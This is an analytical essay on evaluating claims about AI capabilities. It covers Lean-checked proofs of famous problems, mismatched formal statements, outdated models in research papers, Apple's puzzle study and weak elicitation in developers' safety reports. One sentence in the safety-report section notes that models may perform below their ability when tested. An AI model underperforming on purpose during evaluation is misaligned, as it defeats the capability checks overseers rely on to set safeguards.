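The most famous of the autumn's results came with proofs in Lean. A mathematician or an AI writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows, regardless of who wrote it or what they hoped to gain.

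The theorem stated in Lean may not be the one people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that, for positive whole numbers, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two lines state something false.

The more dangerous mistake is a statement that is too easy to prove. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with a requirement that their sum minus the target equal 0. The primes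 3 and 3 therefore count as a solution for 20, because Lean evaluates 6 minus 20 as 0. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the altered statement is true even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

This problem also arises when nobody is trying to deceive. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed it did.

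Three of the 722 papers were wrong because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for the value of the code, because more than half the papers had no Lean code and a single mistake seems to account for all three.

Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician behind Xena tried to compile it, ran out of memory, and declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. The check was sound, but few outsiders could have repeated it on their own computers.

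Even when the code matches the famous problem exactly, a Lean check doesn't show whether the result is new, who had the idea, or how much help the AI received. If someone had translated the ten solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025 into Lean, the kernel could have accepted every one, and Weil's claim would still have been false.

### Navier–Stokes and the question of who had the idea

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow under these equations can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced both a written proof and a Lean version. That is about 100 years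 of agent time if all of them ran throughout.

In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI doesn't mention the force in the opening lines of its announcement, which Human Progress reproduces. The official statement of the problem accepts a breakdown under such a force as a solution, so OpenAI's claim was correct. But many readers will have pictured a fluid with no outside force. About ten weeks later, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for that case, which the mathematician Terence Tao described in November.

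By then, mathematicians had already accused OpenAI of trying to upstage them, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

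The theorem is true on either account, but the two accounts support different claims about what the agents can do. If OpenAI's people knew which method looked promising because others had spent months finding out, the agents showed that they could carry out a very difficult plan. If the agents chose the method without any such hint, they showed more, because choosing a promising method can be the hardest part of a proof. The Lean file can't show which happened, so on this point an evaluator has to weigh the word of two interested parties. The cautious estimate is that the agents carried out a plan whose method was already known to be promising, which is still far beyond anything AI could do in 2025.

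### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined. OpenAI announced a proof on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would work out what the manuscripts meant.

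OpenAI approached David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, who formed a committee of five. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physicist's blog post, interprets the approach as a fairly clear attempt to win approval from a leading figure in the profession. Although the post notes that Gross isn't known for this kind of mathematics, another committee member, Arthur Jaffe, is.

The committee kept the proof private while it worked. *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* (Lausson, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians asked OpenAI to publish it without delay. Their request was reasonable, because everyone except the five people allowed to read the proof had only a claim and an endorsement to judge. The committee released part of the material two weeks after the announcement, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète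 d'OpenAI* (2026).

The committee's fourth statement defended the delay better than its critics might have expected. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer could check whether the formal proof was valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, much as Alper and colleagues had predicted of AI-generated mathematics in general.

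The endorsement deserved considerable weight, even though OpenAI had chosen whom to approach, because the committee did its own work and published findings that embarrassed the company. But it covered less than the announcement did. OpenAI's post had a section headed "Existence of quantum chromodynamics and completions of the Standard Model". Douglas and colleagues had concentrated on pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out quarks and other matter, and on November 25 they released the rest of OpenAI's material marked as unassessed. Even for the pure theory, proving existence is only half of the Millennium problem. The other half, proving that the lightest particle has some mass, was still open.

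### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a statement about the zeta function. If true, it would give the best possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude, without an accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and a huge quantity of Lean code, and adds that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong.

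The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people had confirmed on their own machines.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement.
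4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth addresses a worry about bugs, which was reasonable because programmers had found one in Lean's kernel earlier in the year. The Yang–Mills proof had lacked the first. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before Alpöge's proof, so Anthropic could not have chosen an easier statement to prove.

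Rubinstein (2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run a separate check at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel found no errors. Testing a seller's claim with the seller's own tool would be a serious flaw in most evaluations, but it matters less here because the scripts are public and other people had already reached the same result without Claude Code.

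A claim that comes with the means to check it needs no discount for its source. Suppose, for example, that one in a thousand claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is right. If Alpöge's reputation multiplied the odds by 50, this one would still have only about a 5% chance of being right. Leaving reputation aside, if a false proof would get past all those checkers one time in a million, passing them raises the chance from 0.1% to 99.9%. By the evening of November 21, an evaluator who trusted Anthropic completely should have reached the same conclusion as one who thought it had every reason to exaggerate.

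The exemption covers only the theorem, not the rest of the announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, an accomplished number theorist, as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His account is probably accurate, and it gives Claude generous credit, but he works for the company that sells Claude. The 17 million lines show that Alpöge and Claude could prove the hypothesis together, but not whether Claude could have done it alone or with a less gifted partner.

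People also don't yet understand the proof. Rubinstein's working guide is 265 pages long and still depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on November 25 that the Clay Institute had not yet recognised the result. Neither fact is a reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Few claims outside mathematics can be checked this well. A claimed software exploit comes close, because the software's maker can run it and see whether it works. There is no comparable test for a claim that AI has doubled a laboratory's output.

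### What the 2025 mistake was evidence of

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came thirteen months after Weil's deleted post. In between, some people drew a general conclusion from the post. Olson opened the October 2025 column by writing that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", and called the blunder the latest sign of this.

But the blunder was mainly evidence about Weil. It showed that a senior OpenAI executive would announce a breakthrough without asking the person who kept the list, which is a good reason to distrust the next such post. It showed very little about what GPT-5 could do, since nobody had established that the model tried to solve those ten problems and failed, and even less about later models. Someone who had never heard of the episode would have made better forecasts for 2026 than someone who took it as proof that AI mathematics was hype.

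OpenAI's record was also a poor guide to whether its next claim would be right. It was wrong about the ten Erdős problems but right about the unit distance conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Its incentive to exaggerate was at least as strong in 2026, with a share sale ahead, but it had begun publishing proofs.

A listener would have lost very little by waiting for a check in any of these cases. Bloom corrected Weil almost at once, the Lean community needed a day for the Riemann hypothesis claim, and the Yang–Mills committee needed about a month. A policymaker who had answered "we'll see" to each announcement would have avoided both the false belief of October 2025 and the much larger error of ignoring what came after.

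## When are AI capabilities understated?

Some low estimates of AI capabilities, like the ones that followed Weil's post, are reactions to someone else's exaggeration, but many have ordinary causes. A researcher tests whatever model is at hand, the model does badly, and better ones are available by the time anyone reads the paper. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or may use a test that is faulty or too easy. Developers may not have released their strongest systems. Some sources also benefit when people think a model is weak.

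### Old models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in academic research trail the best models. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They kept 18,574 of the 112,303 records, each a paper that tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education. An AI model did most of the reading, and they checked its work against 231 papers that two people had coded. For each paper, they compared the ECI score of the most capable model it tested with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

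Among the 12,668 papers whose models could be compared with the best one available, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year over most of the period, so this gap is about ten months of progress. The gap also grew by about four points a year. In the winter of 2025–26, the most common model in these papers was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

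The figure of 10.45 depends heavily on an assumption about when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse. For the rest, they assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median was only 3.52 points, or three to four months of progress. Authors who report dates may be more careful than most and choose newer models, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole. But it is close to the result of the one-year assumption, so it is also possible that research often takes longer than 180 days to appear.

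The no-delay figure may be the most useful one for someone reading a new paper, because it shows roughly how far the tested model trails the best one on the day of publication. It matters little to the reader whether the model was already old when the researchers chose it or aged while they waited for a journal. The figure is 14.84 points, which means the model tested in a typical new paper is about as good as the best one on sale 14 months earlier.

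Vague model names add to the uncertainty. Many papers say only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. It placed 810 papers from 2025 at or below that level, but only 174 of them named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead interpreted "ChatGPT" according to the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

Using an old model would do less harm if papers stated clearly what they had tested. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the share rose each year. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and only 2.2% of abstracts stated whether it was on. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may therefore have no way to tell that the researchers used a budget model with no reasoning, tools or web search.

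Critics don't seem to be choosing weak models to find failures. Papers with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive conclusions did, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They reran none of the experiments, and a newer model might fail the same tests. If a paper reports that an older model succeeded, its conclusion probably still holds. Results are most likely to mislead when the older model failed, so a reader should then look for a newer test before assuming the answer has changed.

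They also propose a checklist for authors, called VERSIO-AI, with 13 items in four groups.

| Group | What a paper should report |
|---|---|
| The model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of the test |
| The comparison | Why the researchers chose this tier of model; whether they claim to describe the best AI, AI in ordinary use or one tier; what they compared the model with |
| The set-up | Reasoning on or off; reasoning effort; tools and search; harness; prompts |
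| The conclusions | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

The paper suggests that journals reject without review any submission that omits the exact version, the kind of claim or, where it applies, the reasoning mode. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. The checklist, specified separately, instead requires the version and the test date, and the paper doesn't yet reconcile the two sets of requirements. The date seems worth requiring, since missing dates leave the paper's own main result anywhere from about 4 to 15 points.

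### Apple's puzzles

Even a study of new models can understate AI capabilities if its test is flawed or people read too much into the result. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that reasoning models suffer "a complete accuracy collapse" when puzzles become complex enough. It tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

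One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. On puzzles of medium difficulty, they did better than ordinary models. Near the point of collapse they began to reason less, although they had room to reason more, and giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

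Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. The models had to list every move, and at about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks would exceed their 64,000-token limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right. Lawsen also found that some River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together, had no solution. Under those rules, six or more pairs can't get across in a boat for three, but Apple counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.

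Lawsen was right about River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version, though they wrote only that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at that size. They noted that most models already failed the three-pair version, which takes 11 moves.

The limit on length explains much less. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped early to save space, but Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move came around move 40, and stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move. The 15-disk program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Lawsen ran few trials and the models had probably seen such programs in training.

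*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) retested the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still failed Hanoi at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out output length as the cause. It reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat. The Hanoi failure was therefore real, but the earlier River Crossing result had depended partly on puzzles that were impossible to solve.

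The Hanoi failure may not have been a collapse of reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with five disks in 73% of attempts, with eight disks in 8%, and with ten disks almost never. A graph of these results would look like a collapse, even though the model is equally good at every move.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested a more careful version of this idea, using about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing long lists. The simple calculation fitted poorly because errors weren't independent. They predicted accuracy well in most cases with a formula in which small errors build up inside the model until they cross a threshold, though the formula failed completely in one case. Such a build-up could also explain why Shojaee and colleagues still saw the collapse after they removed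 the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models in the study, but the data are public.

Later work has supported the narrow finding. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) agrees that single models fail after five or six disks, but describes a system built from language models that completed a task of over a million steps, the length of a 20-disk puzzle, without a mistake. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and still reported "reasoning collapse" in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They expect real reasoning to decline gradually, so they take a sudden drop as a sign that models use shallow tricks. But their own formula for Hanoi, which multiplies the chance of getting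 each move right, predicts a sudden drop for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes.

Some of this newer evidence was also out of date. Utsho and colleagues' six models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then 14 months old. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that models need tools for long puzzles of this kind. Its example is GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell from 78% at a depth of 10 to 34% at a depth of 30. GPT-4o was two years old by then and has no reasoning mode. None of these papers covers the models of late 2026.

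The broader conclusions people drew from Apple's paper have held up less well. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that we won't "solve physics" with "systems that can't play Tower of Hanoi on a tower of 8 discs". AI has not solved physics, but within 18 months it had proved famous conjectures in mathematics. Listing hundreds of moves without error is a clerical skill, and a model that lacks it can write a program to list them.

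### Weak elicitation in safety reports

Understatement is more dangerous when a developer is deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded that their models' abilities were not too dangerous. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies seldom explained how their results led to that conclusion, and that they tested the models in ways that made them look weaker than they were.

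OpenAI gave its model o3 four tests of biological knowledge. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI said was "reaching saturation", and matched or beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, and Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them.

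The elicitation complaint rests on cases where somebody got a better result from the same model or the same test.

| Test | First result | With better elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
| A set of hacking tasks, with a Meta model | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) |
| DeepMind's test of AI research | about 0.15, with one attempt | about 0.72, with several attempts |

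Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on the same part of RE-Bench, which was 0.03 higher than the older model by Anthropic's figures. METR's methods had raised the older model's score by 0.30. Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked", so they show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

DeepMind's two scores differ because they are based on different numbers of attempts. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could easily be improved. A tester who allows such a model only one attempt will usually record a failure.

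Small weaknesses in a test also compound. If nine features of the set-up each independently reduce a model's performance by 10%, it keeps only 39% of that performance. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine downgrades to the set-up reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. They measured only three of the nine steps directly on that test, and each of those three also involved a change of model, so the example illustrates compounding but doesn't establish the usual size of the losses.

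A company's conclusion about its model can be true when its tests don't support it. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model had no dangerous hacking ability, even though Meta's test couldn't have shown this. One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that existing tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model that beats experts on them may still be little use in practice. That is a fair reason for OpenAI not to treat o3's biology scores as proof of danger, but it doesn't excuse leaving the reasoning out. The commenter agreed that Anthropic should have explained its own reasoning. Another commenter, who reported previously unknown software flaws found with Claude Sonnet 4, said that testers lacked skill if they couldn't get the model to find any.

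Anthropic's report partly anticipated the point about RE-Bench by stating that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, but Stein-Perlman objects that it didn't explain why. "AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing", an August 2025 post on the same forum, described a change in the companies' argument: their case for safety now depended on the protections around a model instead of on the model's weakness. OpenAI took this approach a year later, saying it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level. This is an improvement, because weak elicitation does less harm when a company doesn't rely on a low score. But Astra's system card still left out the number of items in one internal test, so missing detail remained a problem in 2026.

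Models may also perform below their ability when somebody tests them, which better tools and prompts would not necessarily correct.

### Test ceilings and unreleased systems

Even a good tester will underestimate a new model if the test's questions are no longer hard enough, which was almost true of AISI's shorter hacking tasks when it tested Mythos. Errors in the answer key also lower scores. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%. A saturated test can't rule out danger. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic said this about one of its biology tests in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic left out the warning and said only that the models were below the threshold.

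Estimates based on commercially available models also leave out unreleased ones. *Frontier Lag* measures distance from the best public model, so unreleased systems would make the true gap larger. For example, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a survey of products on sale would have understated the state of the art in hacking. Outsiders can treat the best public model as a minimum, since they can't count systems they don't know about.

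Several of these weaknesses benefit a developer that would face burdensome duties if its model proved dangerous. Such a developer has little reason to spend another month improving its prompts and tools. It can get a low estimate without hiding anything if it stops improving them.

### How low estimates persuade

Viral failures persuade in much the same way as impressive demonstrations, because people see the posted result but not the other attempts. If a model fails at a task 2% of the time and 100 people try it independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will get a failure.

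Apple's paper was a serious experiment, but it went viral as a story about AI failure. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus reports that over 150,000 people read his first post about it, more than any earlier issue of his newsletter. The Guardian adapted the post under a headline about "puzzles a child can do", though few children could list 255 moves without a mistake. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes Willison's view that the title appealed to people who already thought language models were "over-hyped junk". Willison saw the paper as a more thorough version of the trick questions that expose such models' failings.

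Critics of Apple's paper were no more careful. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus calls Lawsen's reply "an error-ridden joke" and says its creator admitted with chagrin that it was a joke. Many people shared it as a refutation anyway. Its point about the impossible puzzles was still correct, so whether it was a joke matters as little as whether Apple's title was fair.

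An expert who says that AI can't yet do something sounds more careful, and so more persuasive, than one who says it can. Deep knowledge of medicine or law makes the judgement seem safer still, but it doesn't include knowing how to get the best from a model. A low estimate also isn't always cautious, since a safety evaluator who assumes a model is weak may let a dangerous one through. DeepMind's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely" help with key steps towards a weapon sounds measured, but it gives the reader no standard to check it against.

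A stale study may have been right when the researchers did the work, and it still has peer review and exact percentages behind it. People can go on citing it long after the models have changed, as with METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025. Readers can often detect the problem by looking for the model's name and the test date. Most papers omit the date, but if they name the exact model, its release date at least shows how old the evidence is.

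## How should a claim be turned into an estimate?

When a model has just launched, the evidence about it is usually an announcement from a source with a stake in the claim, the record of earlier models and perhaps one outside test. An evaluator can combine these with simple arithmetic using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The procedure has six steps.

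1. Restate the claim in full.
2. Take a starting estimate from the trend of past models.
3. Ask how likely the source was to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false.
4. Add further evidence only if it is independent of the evidence already counted.
5. State the result as a range.
6. Name a future result that would change it.

### A claim that could turn out false

If a developer announces that its new model is a leap in hacking ability, nobody can show that the claim is wrong, because a leap can be any size. A testable version would be that the model on sale, in the harness customers get, is more than six months ahead of the trend on a named index of cybersecurity tests. Restating a claim may also mean splitting it in two, as Epoch AI did when it judged Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws separately from its skill at finding them.

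An evaluator can use an index to convert months of progress into points. Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year on its general index, the ECI, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Six months of progress is therefore about 7 points. On that trend, a record-setting model launched on December 3 would score about 169, so a model six months ahead of the trend would need about 176.

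### The starting estimate

Leads that large have been rare. Epoch AI fitted its trend line to 13 reasoning models, each of which held the record when it came out. The one furthest above the line, OpenAI's o1, was only about six weeks ahead. The next model could land further from the line than these did, because the line was fitted to them. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval allows for this, and in early December it runs from 165 to 175. A score of 176 falls just above it, so the chance of a six-month lead in general ability is below 5%.

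Trends can also break. Before reasoning models, the best models gained only about 6 points a year. o1-mini was seven or eight months ahead of that trend in September 2024, and o1 was about sixteen months ahead that December. But the size of these leads depends on how one estimates the earlier trend. Using an earlier set of scores, Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, which they deliberately chose as the worst time to make one, would have been only slightly too low over the next year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in 2024 but cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

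Large leads are probably more common in a single field than in general ability, since a model can be strong in one area and ordinary in others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where it trails Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at building exploits. The example here therefore starts at 20%. That number is a judgement, because nobody seems to have counted such leads field by field. It would be far too high for a claim about general ability.

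The evaluator should choose the starting number without using the announcement. Otherwise the announcement counts twice.

### What the announcement adds

Suppose the developer would announce a leap 95% of the time if it had one, and 60% of the time if it didn't. With a starting estimate of 20%, 200 out of 1,000 launches like this one would be real leaps, and the developer would announce 190 of them. It would also announce a leap at 480 of the other 800. Of the 670 announcements, 190 would be true, so the announcement raises the estimate to 28%.

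The two rates affect the estimate only through their ratio. This likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 95 divided by 60, or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would leave the estimate unchanged.

The developer would have said nothing about a leap at the remaining 330 launches, and only ten of those would be real leaps. If it had said nothing this time, the estimate would therefore have fallen from 20% to 3%. When a developer boasts at most launches, a boast changes the estimate only a little, and much less than silence would.

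The 60% is the hardest of these numbers to know, so the table shows how the estimate changes with it. The third column gives the estimate after an outside test also finds a leap, using error rates explained below.

| Chance of announcing a leap without having one | After the announcement | After a positive outside test as well | After silence instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 95% | 1% |
| 30% | 44% | 86% | 2% |
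| 60% | 28% | 76% | 3% |
| 80% | 23% | 70% | 6% |
| 95% | 20% | 67% | 20% |

Before any test, the estimate ranges from 20% to 70%, depending mostly on how honest the evaluator guesses the developer is. After the test, the range narrows to between 67% and 95%. A good test can therefore make up for much of the evaluator's uncertainty about the developer's honesty.

### What a source's record can show

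A developer's past launches are the best guide to the 60%. The evaluator lists them, notes which ones the developer presented as leaps, and checks each against what outsiders later measured. The evaluator then calculates the share of ordinary models that the developer called leaps. People more often quote the share of claimed leaps that proved real, but that figure can mislead badly.

Imagine two companies that have each announced ten leaps, three of them real. The first has launched only those ten models, so it has called every model a leap, and its next announcement carries no information. The second has launched 40 models and accurately described the other 30 as ordinary, so it exaggerated 7 of its 37 ordinary models, or about 19%. Although 30% of each company's claims came true, a listener who gives a new model a 20% chance of being a leap should stay at 20% after the first company's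 next announcement but move to 57% after the second's.

The scoring also has to use the restated claim. OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The trend predicted an ECI of about 165 for that day, and Lee's figure is 166, so the launch was an ordinary step in general ability. It might count as a leap in hacking, because Astra scored about twice as high as its predecessor in Irregular's test of complete attacks. An evaluator who scored the original claim simply as "hype" or "not hype" would draw the wrong conclusion about one of these two abilities.

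Developers' track records are short, which limits what evaluators can learn from them. If a developer had called 8 of 13 ordinary models leaps, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 86%, which would put the estimate after its next announcement anywhere from 43% down to 22%. Of the 13 record-setting models behind Epoch AI's trend, OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one, so evaluators could learn little about Google or Anthropic from even a careful count. Developers' staff and policies also change. A track record can justify moving the 60% up or down a fair way, but it seldom justifies setting it near zero or 100%.

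### Adding a test

Suppose an outside body then tests the model. Its test detects 80% of real leaps and raises a false alarm for 10% of ordinary models. Among the 670 announced leaps, it would come back positive for 152 of the 190 real ones and 48 of the 480 others. Since 152 of those 200 positives are real, a positive result raises the estimate to 76%. A negative result would lower it to 8%.

The test moves the estimate much further than the announcement did because its likelihood ratio is 8, but that ratio applies only if the test is independent of the announcement. The benchmark table in the launch post is part of the announcement, and so is an article based on it. Similarly, ten endorsers who attended the same briefing count as little more than one. The result must also be relevant to the restated claim. AISI described Mythos Preview as "a step up" in a landscape where cyber performance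 was "already rapidly improving". This assessment is independent and favourable, but it doesn't show that Mythos was ahead of the trend, because a model exactly on a rising trend is also a step up.

False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get. Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden accelerations in AI progress and tested it on simulated data that contained none. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Detecting a change in the speed of progress is different from judging whether one model is ahead, but the result shows that a reasonable method can have a high false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 38% instead of 10%, the positive test would raise the estimate only to 45%.

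The same detector also narrowly missed a real change. On historical data, it measured a 1.95-fold speedup in progress in spring 2024, just under the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate, not to settle the matter alone.

### A range, and what would change it

The 76% estimate depends on every input being right. To get a range, the evaluator can change one input at a time. A starting probability of 5% instead of 20% gives 40%, the higher false-alarm rate gives 45%, and a developer that exaggerates only 30% of the time gives 86%. A fair summary would be "probably a leap, with a best guess of three in four and a range of 40% to 86%".

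The size of the lead also needs a range, because "seven months ahead" sounds much more certain than the estimate is. If seven months is the middle of Epoch AI's range of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview, the chance that the lead was more than six months is roughly two in three.

Reasonable choices of method can change an estimate substantially. Anthropic's system card for Mythos compared the slope of its capability trend before and after a chosen earlier model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that card, the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the breakpoint. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos, which made its score less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, concluded that Mythos was no break in the trend given its greater size and the time that had passed, but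 that being able to build larger models again was effectively a break in itself. Reporting only the 4.28, or only "no trend break", would have hidden most of this disagreement.

Naming a result in advance that would change the estimate guards against explaining it away later. An evaluator who can't think of any result that would lower the estimate isn't basing it on evidence. In the example, the evaluator could write that a second outside test, with the same error rates but different tasks, would raise the estimate from 76% to 96% if positive and lower it to 41% if negative.

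### Why a flat percentage cut is wrong

Many careful readers use a simpler rule and take a fixed fraction, such as a fifth, off whatever a company claims. This would reduce a score of 85% on the science test GPQA to 68%, which is almost certainly too low, given how closely Epoch AI's reruns matched the published scores. But the company's inference from that score, that the model reasons like a scientist, may deserve a much larger discount than a fifth.

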